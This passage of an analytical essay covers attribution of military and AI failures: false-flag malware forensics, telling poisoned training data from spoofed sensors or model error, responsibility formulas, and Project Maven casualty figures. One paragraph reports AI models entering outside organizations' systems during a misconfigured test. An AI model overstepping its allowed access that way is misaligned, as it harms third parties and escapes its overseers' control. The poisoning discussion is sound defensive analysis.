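On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the official website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also stopped the gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread to more computers and wiped files on shared drives.

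Experts soon gave conflicting accounts of who was behind the attack. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, from the research arm of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes the confusion. One company found links to Chinese groups. Another found similarities to Lazarus, a group that many researchers connect to North Korea, but declined to name a culprit. Anonymous American officials blamed Russian military spies. Microsoft said the malware used a known exploit, then retracted the claim a couple of days later. Rascagneres and Mercer (2018), whose team at Cisco Talos had named the malware, also describe conflicting stories in the press.

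Some of the resemblances meant little, because different groups build on the same public tools. The Rich header seemed to be much better evidence. Microsoft's programming software puts this record in most of the programs it builds, listing the tools used and how many pieces each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, and Kaspersky knew of no other file with the same header.

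Kaspersky's researchers doubted the match partly because the sister of North Korea's leader was at the opening ceremony, which made it an odd target for North Korea. Lazarus had also protected its hidden components with passwords of more than 30 characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". The researchers therefore compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe.

Securelist explains the comparison in a separate technical post. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998 and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file into a program built with different tools.

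The attackers may also have made a mistake. Someone in France uploaded another copy of the wiper on the day of the attack. Its timestamp indicates that the attackers built it less than two hours after the malware struck the Pyeongchang hotels. This copy shut computers down immediately instead of waiting an hour, and its header appeared genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. Timestamps are also easy to forge, so this copy supports the finding but would not establish it alone.

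The headers should match whether Lazarus wrote the malware or somebody wanted to frame Lazarus, so the perfect match could not distinguish between these two main explanations, even though it had looked like the best evidence in the case. The mismatch between the header and the code was more informative, because the forger had changed one and not the other. Investigators who suspect planted evidence should look for two records that an honest process would keep consistent and that a forger might not think to change together.

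Exposing the forgery did not show who made it. Kaspersky noticed methods that a Russian-language group called Sofacy had used before, then asked whether somebody was framing Sofacy as well. Some readers may distrust a Russian company that stops short of blaming Russia. That is a fair reason to consult other sources about who was responsible, but not to doubt the forgery, because anyone with the file can repeat the comparison.

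Officials took more than two and a half years to name a culprit, and a government deciding how to respond to a wrongful strike will rarely have that long. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over several attacks including this one. John Demers, a senior department official, said the officers had tried to pin this attack on North Korea (The Moscow Times, 2020). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attacks to a GRU unit "with high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

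### What each explanation predicts for an AI system

Investigators can make much the same comparison for AI as the one that exposed the false header. They can list the evidence they would expect from a spoofed sensor, from poisoned training data and from an ordinary model mistake, instead of asking whether a wrong label looks suspicious.

| | Spoofed sensor | Poisoned training data | Ordinary model error |
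|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded input | Already false when it reaches the model | Accurate | Accurate, but often blurred, distant or unusual |
| Other sensors | Disagree with the spoofed one | Agree with the input | Agree with the input |
| Pattern of errors | Several receivers in one area go wrong at once | Errors cluster on one object, place or marking | Errors become more common as conditions get harder |
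| A second model with different training data | Makes the same mistake on the recorded input | Usually gives the right answer | Often struggles with the same images |
| Records | Radio monitoring picks up an extra transmitter | Somebody added or relabelled examples without a clear reason | Tests before deployment produced similar mistakes |
| What else could look like this | A broken receiver | A chance pattern in honest data | Poisoning that weakens the model generally |

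The fourth test probably takes the fewest resources if an army already has a second model. Investigators give both models the input that the weapon recorded. If both report a launcher and the drone's other camera shows an empty road, the sensor is more likely to be at fault. If only the deployed model is wrong, they should look at its training. If both models misread an accurate but blurred picture, that suggests an ordinary error, unless both developers used the same corrupted training images.

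Finding a trigger is weaker evidence of poisoning than it may seem, because models often learn shortcuts by accident. If most of the launchers in the training images stood on sand and most of the lorries on tarmac, the model may treat sand as a sign of a launcher and consistently mistake lorries in the desert for launchers. Investigators would then find a reliable trigger that no attacker had planted. To distinguish an accidental shortcut from poisoning, they need to know where the images came from, who labelled them, and whether anyone gained from that particular mistake.

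The causes can also combine. An enemy who learns that a classifier mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers can park such lorries beside a hospital. The enemy hasn't touched the software, and the tests in the table would correctly indicate an ordinary model error. But the failure is also hostile interference, because the enemy arranged the scene to produce the error. Investigators would have to find out how the lorries got there.

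A search that finds no attack rules out only the attacks that the investigators could have detected. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the financial firm could search its documents and logs thoroughly, find nothing and still know very little about the training data. Its report should say only that it found no attack on the parts it examined.

### How likely an attack is after suspicious evidence

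It is easy, but often wrong, to conclude that a failure was probably an attack because it would be strange as an accident. Bayes' rule shows why. Investigators start with the odds of an attack before seeing any evidence. For each piece of evidence, they multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if there was an attack than if there was not.

Take the drone that mistook a lorry for a launcher, and suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that one in every 200 such mistakes results from an attack. The odds of an attack are then 1 to 199. Investigators next find an odd pattern painted on the lorry's roof. Such patterns appear in 60 percent of attacks but only 3 percent of ordinary errors, so the find is 20 times as likely if there was an attack.

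The new odds of an attack are 20 to 199, a probability of about 9 percent. An attack has gone from very unlikely to fairly unlikely. Among 20,000 mistakes, 100 result from attacks, and 60 of those involve a pattern. The other 19,900 are ordinary, and 3 percent of them, or 597, also involve a pattern. So 60 of the 657 lorries with patterns, or about 9 percent, were part of an attack.

More evidence can change the answer. Each row below assumes everything in the rows above it.

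| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of finding it after an attack | Chance of finding it after an ordinary error | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| An odd pattern on the roof | 60% | 3% | 20 to 199 | 9% |
| Covering the pattern corrects the label | 90% | 15% | 120 to 199 | 38% |
| Three other misread vehicles have the same pattern | 50% | 1% | 6,000 to 199 | 97% |

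How common attacks are matters as much as the evidence in a particular case. On a front where the enemy is known to be attacking sensors and models, perhaps one mistake in ten results from an attack. The painted pattern alone would then raise the probability of an attack to about 69 percent. Two competent investigators can therefore disagree about the same roof because they assume different rates of attack, and discussing those rates will help them more than debating the paint.

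The calculation also goes wrong if investigators count the same evidence twice. For example, a drone's map display and its navigation log may both show a sudden jump in position. If both take their position from one receiver, the second record adds almost no evidence of spoofing to the first.

Planted evidence weakens a clue by making it more common in cases where there was no attack. If a contractor sometimes paints a pattern on the wreck to make a faulty model look attacked, patterns might turn up in 5 percent of ordinary errors instead of 3. A pattern would then be only 12 times as likely after an attack as after an ordinary error, and the probability that a wreck with a pattern was attacked would fall from 9 percent to just under 6.

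Finding no pattern on the roof is also evidence, and it lowers the probability of an attack from 0.5 percent to about 0.2 percent. The probability stays above zero because 40 percent of attacks leave no pattern. "Ruling out" an attack can therefore only mean showing that it is unlikely enough for the decision at hand.

Different decisions require different levels of confidence that an attack occurred. Suppose that suspending the classifier for two days would lose one unit of military value, and leaving a compromised classifier in service would lose 50. Suspending it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 2 percent, so a 9 percent chance is more than enough, though it is far too low to justify accusing another country. This is the best argument for checking for an attack first, and it doesn't depend on believing that one occurred.

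### Failures without an author

Rascagneres and Mercer write of Olympic Destroyer that "the malware did not write itself". Cyber attribution usually starts from something a person plainly made, so there is an author to find. A model's wrong label may have no such author. Thousands of people may have taken and labelled the training images without any of them intending the model to confuse pipes with rockets.

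Lin makes clear that people who attribute cyberattacks normally begin after somebody has established foul play. A missile, however, may miss because of a software flaw or because its operator aimed it at a shadow. Investigators who borrow the methods without first establishing foul play will compare suspects and pick the most likely one. If they consider three governments and leave out the possibility that nobody attacked, the three probabilities must add up to 100 percent, however weak the evidence is. Investigators of a failed AI system will usually need to include that possibility, and it will often be the most probable one.

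The claim that a failure was an attack can also become impossible to disprove. Traces of an intruder support it, but if investigators find none, somebody may say that the intruder was too skilled to leave any. Some intruders are that skilled. But if an attack would have left exactly the same evidence as an accident, that evidence gives investigators no reason to think an attack more likely than they did at the start.

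An autonomous system's failure can also look like an attack. When Anthropic's models entered the systems of outside organizations in 2026, the intrusions could have looked to those organizations like ordinary hacking. Tracing the machines would have led to a security test run by people who had not meant to attack anyone. Lin allowed for a perpetrator that is a program "set by someone to run autonomously", but that description assumes that whoever set it running wanted the attack. In Anthropic's case, people had misconfigured the test and the models chose the actions within it, so asking which human was at the keyboard would have produced a misleading answer.

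### When a state says that it was an accident

Between states, the suspicion is reversed. The country that was hit wonders whether a supposed accident was an attack, and the country responsible has good reason to call an attack an accident.

Lin imagines that a warship from a country called Elbonia fires a missile that damages an American ship in peacetime, and Elbonia says the captain acted without orders. States are generally responsible for what their armed forces do, so Elbonia has to prove the claim. It could prosecute the captain, let Americans interview the crew, hand over the captain's orders, share recordings from the bridge and the ship's messages, apologize or pay reparations. The orders, messages and interviews are the most useful for establishing the cause, because they could show that Elbonia is lying. An apology is easier to offer, and Elbonia could give the same one whether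 or not the captain had orders.

India faced this problem in 2022. On the evening of 9 March an Indian supersonic missile crossed into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the incursion the next day. On 11 March India's defence ministry said a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, and it ordered an inquiry. In August the Indian Air Force said the missile was a BrahMos, a cruise missile India had developed with Russia. It now blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

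The difference between the two explanations does not show that India was lying. The ministry named a cause before its inquiry had reported, and early judgements are usually less reliable than later ones. The ministry would have done better to say that the launch was unintended and that nobody yet knew why. A state can often establish quickly that it gave no order to fire, long before it can say whether a fault or a crew was responsible.

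Most of the other evidence fits an accident. India fired one unarmed missile, did not follow it with anything and admitted the launch within two days. The US State Department said it had no indication that the launch was anything other than an accident. The main rival explanation is that India was testing Pakistan's air defences. Such a test would also have involved a single unarmed missile, so that fact does little to distinguish the two explanations. The dismissals are slightly stronger evidence of an accident. One of the officers challenged the dismissal in court and argued that the training had covered only maintenance duties. If the government had punished the officer for following a secret order, the officer would have had a strong reason to reveal it.

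India still did less than it could have. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it straight away, and it rejected the August findings. India did not grant Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. A warning while the missile was in the air would have been unusually good evidence of an accident, since a country testing a neighbour's defences would be unlikely to warn that neighbour.

The Polish case is harder. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with hundreds of drones, about 20 drones entered Poland, some of them from Belarus. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several. Many were a cheap type that Russia often sends unarmed as decoys. Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course and that it had warned Poland. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and offered to discuss the matter. President Trump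 said it might have been a mistake. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not, and the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that one or two drones might stray, but not 19 in seven hours.

Sikorski's argument is strong if the drones went astray independently. If each of 400 drones had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of wandering into Poland, about four would be expected and 20 would be almost impossible. But jamming can affect many drones on the same route, so a large group could stray together. The jamming would have had to happen repeatedly or last a long time to explain arrivals spread over seven hours. The absence of warheads doesn't settle whether the drones were sent deliberately, because stray decoys and drones sent to test NATO's reaction could both be unarmed.

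The routes stored in the recovered drones would be much better evidence of intent than the number of drones. A destination inside Poland would be hard to explain as an accident. A destination in western Ukraine, together with a record of lost satellite signals shortly before the drone turned, would support Belarus's account. Russia could have offered its flight plans for comparison. Instead it denied having targets in Poland, which doesn't explain how the drones got there. Based on the public evidence from that month, a deliberate incursion seems more likely than not, with moderate confidence at best.

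Neither case depended on a trained model. A state that blamed one would find its claim harder to prove, because outsiders cannot inspect how a classifier reached its output as they can read a captain's orders. The state could let a neutral laboratory run the recorded input through the saved model to see whether the mistake recurs. It could also publish a hash of the model within hours of the incident, which would reveal nothing secret but would let others detect any later substitution. Even if the mistake recurred every time, the state could have known about the fault and sent the weapon anyway, so the other side would also want to see the test results that the state's commanders had before the launch.

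## Whether the causes can be divided into shares

India first blamed a technical malfunction for the missile that landed in Pakistan, and later blamed three officers. Both explanations could be true, since a fault and a breach of procedure can together cause a launch. People who accept this often want to know how much each cause contributed. If an inquiry could show that a failure was 70 percent due to the machine and 30 percent due to the crew, people who look first at the decision-makers would disagree less with people who look first at the technology.

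Researchers have proposed several formulas that produce such numbers, but the formulas measure different things. The same reviewer can score 100 percent on one and about 2 percent on another.

### Two faults that were each enough

Courts often use the *but-for test*, which counts an act as a cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The test works well for Kenwood, where each step was necessary, but it fails when two faults were each enough to cause the injury.

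Suppose a classifier marks a civilian van as hostile. A database also lists the van as hostile, because nobody removed the entry after a fighter sold the van. Either source alone is enough to put the van on the list of proposed targets. A reviewer approves a strike, which kills the driver.

The classifier's error fails the but-for test because, without it, the database would still have put the van on the list. The database's error fails for the same reason. Without the reviewer's approval there would have been no strike, so under this test the reviewer is the only cause, even though both sources gave the reviewer false information. If someone had updated the database, the classifier's error would have counted as a cause, although the classifier would have behaved the same way. An investigator who relies on this test will therefore find less wrong with software that has two such faults than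 with software that has one.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* that handles such cases, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains it. Investigators first write a causal model, which is a list of variables and a rule for how each one depends on the others. In the van example, one rule is that the van goes on the list if the classifier or the database marks it as hostile. The other is that the strike happens if the van is on the list and the reviewer approves. The investigators then make four checks.

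1. The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
2. In some setting of the other variables, changing the suspected cause would have prevented the harm.
3. With the suspected cause back in place, the harm still happens in that setting, even if the investigators return any of the other variables to their actual values.
4. The suspected cause contains no irrelevant details.

If the database had been correct, there would have been a strike with the classifier's error and no strike without it, so the error is a cause. The stale database entry is a cause by the same argument. The reviewer's approval is a cause without any such supposition.

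The third check matters when one fault causes the harm before another can, which philosophers call *preemption*. Their usual example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle, where one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suppose the software searches the database only when the classifier finds nothing. The classifier marked the van, so the software did not search. To count the stale entry as a cause, investigators would have to suppose that the classifier found nothing. The strike must then still happen when they set the search's contribution back to what it actually was, which was nothing. But this takes the van off the list and the strike does not happen, so the stale entry fails the check.

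The definition cannot determine which model is right. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because it moves the argument to how the world works. That view seems right for the order in which the software consulted its sources, since investigators could check it in the logs or the program itself. The choice of variables is harder to settle. If a model has no variable for training, nobody can use it to find that poor training was a cause. Someone who blames the organization and someone who blames the reviewer could therefore both apply the definition correctly and still disagree.

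### Degrees of responsibility

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, something either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend this definition by giving each cause a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that investigators must change before the outcome depends on the suspected cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

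The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one supporter's vote decides the result, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

For the van, the reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1. The classifier has a degree of 1/2, because investigators must change one other fact, the stale entry, before the strike depends on the classifier. These figures change with the causal model.

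| How the system worked | Classifier | Stale database | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source could put the van on the list | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The software searched the database only if the classifier found nothing | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both sources had to mark the van as hostile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either source was enough, and two reviewers approved when one approval was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 each |

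The classifier has two possible values in the second row because investigators have to choose which suppositions to allow. If they hold fixed the fact that the database search contributed nothing, the strike depends on the classifier alone. But this means supposing that the classifier found nothing and that the search somehow missed the stale entry. If they reject that combination as impossible, they have to suppose instead that the stale entry was absent, and the classifier's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the bottle example.

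These degrees are not shares, since those in the first row add up to 2. They also don't measure care, so a reviewer who studied the van for an hour has the same degree as one who approved the strike in two seconds. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The *degree of blame* is a separate quantity that accounts for what someone knew. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. If the reviewer thought there was a 5 percent chance that the van was civilian, the degree of blame for killing a civilian is 0.05. If the reviewer should have known that the classifier was wrong about 30 percent of such vans, the figure based on that knowledge is 0.3. The formula doesn't determine which figure a court should use, which is usually what the lawyers are arguing about.

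### Shares that add up to one

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and it produces shares. Chockler and Halpern mention it as a possible refinement because their formula gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. The Shapley value would give the only voter the whole share and each of the 100 winning voters a hundredth.

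To use it for the van, investigators imagine adding the three faults one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. For each order, they assign the whole harm to the fault that completes it, and then they average these assignments. In four orders, the approval comes after at least one false record and completes the harm. In the other two, the approval comes first and the false record added second completes the harm. The reviewer's share is therefore 4/6, and the classifier and the database get 1/6 each.

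The shares now add up to 1, but they depend on how investigators group the parts. If investigators treat the classifier and the database as one item called "the software", the software and the reviewer were both necessary and get half each. The software's share rises from a third to a half, although the facts are the same. The calculation also ignores preemption, so the database would still get a sixth even if the software had never opened the stale entry.

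The choice of baseline matters more. Removing a fault means replacing it with something else, and a reviewer's fault has several possible replacements. The shares below are rounded.

| What investigators compare the reviewer with | Reviewer | Classifier | Stale database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who rejects the strike | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of such errors | 53% | 23% | 23% |
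| Automatic approval | 0% | 50% | 50% |

All three are reasonable comparisons. A prosecutor might compare the reviewer with a careful reviewer, while an army deciding whether to keep the reviewer's post might use automatic approval as the baseline. Because the percentage depends on the baseline, an inquiry that reports only "67 percent human" leaves out a necessary assumption.

Shares also shrink as more people become involved. If an analyst, a commander and a lawyer could each have stopped a strike, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 but, leaving the software aside, a Shapley share of one third. Adding a fourth person who signs everything reduces each share to a quarter, though the first three behaved as before. An organization could therefore reduce everyone's share by collecting more signatures. American tort law limits this to some extent. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle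 that a second wrongdoer does not reduce the first one's responsibility, and the doctrine that a victim may recover the full loss from either wrongdoer.

None of this accounts for the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold 999 pounds, on which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish and another dumps 100. Most people would hold the first more responsible. But neither load alone would have collapsed the porch, so the Shapley shares are equal. (Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch.) Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each cause a weight. That works for rubbish, which investigators can weigh, but they have no common unit for comparing a false label with a hasty approval.

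### How much the reviewer adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much a person contributes on average over many decisions. They object that 1/(k+1) applies only to a known set of past actions, which is little use to someone designing a system. In their measure, X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification:

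Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

H stands for *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability in bits. For each possible outcome, one multiplies its probability p by log₂(1/p), and then adds the results. H(X) is how unpredictable the person's decisions are, H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable the person's decisions remain once the machine's output is known. The result is 0 if the machine's output completely predicts the decision and 1 if it says nothing about it. (In their 2019 paper on the measure, the formula subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y).)

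Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 vehicles hostile. The reviewer approves strikes on 45 of those 50 and on 5 of the others. That is half of all the vehicles, so the entropy of the reviewer's decision, H(X), is 1 bit. The reviewer follows the label 90 percent of the time, so the entropy that remains once the label is known is about 0.47 bits. The reviewer's responsibility is therefore 47 percent. If the reviewer followed the label 99 percent of the time, that responsibility would be 8 percent.

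The result depends heavily on which decisions investigators include. For example, the reviewer approved 99 percent of 1,000 recommended strikes, whether the targets were right or wrong. If investigators have only the log of recommendations, the formula gives the reviewer 100 percent of the responsibility, because the machine's output is always "strike" and cannot help predict which strikes the reviewer rejected. If they add 9,000 vehicles that the machine labelled civilian and the reviewer left alone, the reviewer's share falls to about 2 percent.

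The careful reviewer, who caught 40 of the 50 wrong targets and approved the rest, scores only about 5 percent on the larger set. The score is low, even though the reviewer prevented 80 percent of the wrongful strikes, because the formula counts every decision equally and the reviewer agreed with the machine on nearly all of them. The formula measures how far a reviewer's decisions depart from the machine's, not how much good the reviewer does. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 percent, while a reviewer who checked every vehicle thoroughly and always agreed, because the machine was always right, would score zero.

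The measure is more useful for predicting whether a planned review step will affect decisions. Douer and Meyer model the reviewer and the machine as two detectors and define the sensitivity of each as how well it separates targets from everything else. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as a fully rational reviewer, the reviewer's responsibility falls below 20 percent. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the reviewer's responsibility is close to zero. That responsibility rises again to 40 or 50 percent if the reviewer and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the reviewer then has reason to go against the machine's output even when the machine is accurate. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human makes much difference.

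The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how accurate the machine is and has separate information about the target. A reviewer who sees only the machine's label and picture has less to add.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the formula with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments. In one, 60 students sorted factory items as good or defective by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to have longer rectangles, but the lengths for good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified each item. Each student did either an easy or a hard version of the task, and worked with both a good system, right 87 percent of the time, and a poor one, right 69 percent of the time.

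| Student's own ability to tell the items apart | System | Responsibility if the student used the system optimally | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when students with the hard task used the good system. They should have followed it nearly always but often overruled it, and on average they did worse than the system would have done alone. Their responsibility was higher because they interfered in ways that made the results worse. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it means that a larger human share is not always safer.

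The students also rated their own contribution, for example by scoring from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the system. These ratings correlated strongly with the formula's results, so people seem to notice when a machine contributes more than they do. The correlation does not show that they felt the right amount of responsibility, because nobody knows what percentage a rating of 3 represents. Sorting rectangles for points also differs greatly from approving a strike. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a further demonstration of the measure, describes its analysis as only an initial step towards quantifying responsibility in real systems.

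### Whether many cases can answer what one cannot

Even if nobody can divide the causes of one strike into shares, it may be possible to estimate from hundreds of strikes how much harm a system adds. Chockler and Halpern discuss a civilian example in which spraying a field with insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. Of every 30 colds after spraying, 20 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the spraying caused any particular cold is one third.

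This reasoning assumes that spraying never prevents a cold. Targeting software could easily prevent some errors while causing others. Suppose civilians come to harm in 20 of every 100 strikes without the software and in 30 with it. The software may have added 10 harmful strikes, or it may have prevented 10 and added 20. It caused one third of the 30 harmful strikes in the first case and two thirds in the second. From these figures we can conclude only that it caused at least one third, and only if nothing else changed.

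Something close to this comparison now exists for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone video and other imagery. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the news outlet The Intercept and the casualty monitor Airwars, begins with an attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim.

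If that account is right, the detection and the commander's order were probably both necessary, so each would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. But the detection was accurate, because there was a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and the published account does not establish who or what made that judgement. A detection can therefore have a large causal share even if the model made no error.

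*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation that Airwars published, cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson in reporting that Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures.

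| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 89 extra strikes would have killed about 35 people. The rate also rose to 0.52, which by itself would have added about 8 deaths to the original 64 strikes. The other 11 of the 54 additional deaths occurred only because both the number of strikes and the rate rose.

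The rise in the proportion of harmful strikes is less certain. The rounded figures are consistent with 9 harmful strikes among the 64 earlier ones and 31 among the 153 later ones. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

Several other things also changed. The Intercept (2019) reports that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which relaxed the targeting rules. Bot Mutiny's summary adds that lower-ranking commanders gained authority to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. The designation covered about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not separate strict rules from loose ones. The War Horse, an American outlet that covers the military, describes another loosening in 2016, when the Obama administration allowed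 strikes to protect African troops as well as Americans.

Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Airwars counted 19 in 2016, according to The War Horse. The US military's Africa Command counted 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that strikes nearly doubled in 2017, when Maven was present for a month at most.

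The casualty figures are also disputed. By early 2020, Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths since 2007, while Africa Command acknowledged two (The Intercept, *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*, 2020). Africa Command has said that the armed group al-Shabaab spreads old or doctored footage and pressures people into making false claims. Airwars' own totals are hard to reconcile. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths from declared or likely American actions over the whole campaign, but the two minimums in the new comparison add up to 104 for just four years. Probably either the new count includes strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or Airwars has revised its records. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so collection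 methods may also have changed during the "after" period.

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, and does not claim that it caused the increase. That is fair, but this comparison could not have shown a reduction either. Under the looser rules, even more people might have been killed without Maven, or fewer.

Investigators would learn more by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but the military may be unable to tell which strikes used it. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior official said Maven had helped identify the targets that night. The military first told reporters that nothing indicated the use of AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the official had described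 (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

### When a percentage means something

When causes act separately, investigators can work out each one's share of a failure. If bad labels put 30 civilian vehicles on a target list and outdated records put 10 different ones there, the labels account for 75 percent of the false entries, and correcting the labels would remove exactly those 30. In other cases, even perfect records of the failure may not be enough to assign shares.

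The effects of Maven and the looser rules probably depended on each other. Suppose software proposes many doubtful targets, which reviewers reject under strict rules but often approve under loose ones. The table uses invented numbers to show harmful strikes per 100.

| | Strict rules | Loose rules |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 10 | 12 |
| Software | 10 | 24 |

Adding the software and loosening the rules together cause 14 more harmful strikes than making neither change. Removing the software would prevent 12 of them, and restoring the strict rules would prevent all 14. Those figures add up to 26 because 12 of the strikes need both causes and are counted twice. The Shapley shares, 6 for the software and 8 for the rules, do add up to 14, but removing the software would still prevent 12 harmful strikes rather than 6.

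The four numbers in the table are more useful than any division of them because a commander can see from them what each available change would do. An inquiry into a single failure can sometimes get similar numbers from controlled replay, in which investigators change the classifier, the reviewer's screen or both and record how often the error recurs. If either change alone would have prevented the death, the inquiry can report that, along with the baseline it used for each change. Assigning each cause a percentage of the death would then add no information about what happened.

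## Whether blame reaches the right party

Even with a good causal account of a failure, commanders, courts and the public still have to decide whom to blame. They may punish an operator for a fault in the system, excuse a person because a machine was involved, or clear the machine because it met its specification, even when the specification was the problem. Writers on military AI worry about all three mistakes, but the evidence that people make them is uneven.

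### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents in automated systems, along with their press coverage, and argued that a human can take the blame for such an accident while the technology keeps its good reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to reduce the force on the people inside, though here the human protects the technology. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers who work in industry, adds in its summary that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

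*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why the nearest operator tends to get blamed. The operator is often the easiest person to sue, and the operator's part in the accident, usually a failure to step in quickly or well enough, is the easiest for outsiders to see. A contractor's decision about screen layout ten years earlier is much harder to see.

Even skilled operators can end up in this position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm caused by military teams that include AI, describes some who understand the situation but feel like a cog in the machine. Others never understand it, because they have too little time, the wrong information, or a system that has worked so well that they stopped watching it closely. In *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, Bellotti (2021) describes how this can also happen more slowly. Intelligence analysts learn their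 trade through years of dull annotation work. If software takes over that work, the people who supervise the software may no longer be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, but they will still get the blame. Bellotti ran engineering teams at a company that sells AI to the military, and customers were asking for the product Bellotti warned against.

The label is easy to apply to anyone punished after an incident that involved a computer, so it needs a test. A fair test would require that an authority blamed the operator, that someone else had more control over what went wrong, and that this other party escaped blame. An operator can meet all three conditions and still have made a mistake. Two military accidents show how hard the second condition is to establish. Neither involved a trained model, but both involved software that its users did not fully understand.

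### The Chinook crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter left Northern Ireland for Inverness, carrying 25 police officers, army officers and civil servants who worked in security and intelligence. It flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The pilots were Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook. Their aircraft was a newly upgraded Mark 2, which had arrived at their base two days earlier. The upgrade added a computer system called FADEC (full authority digital electronic control) to manage the engines.

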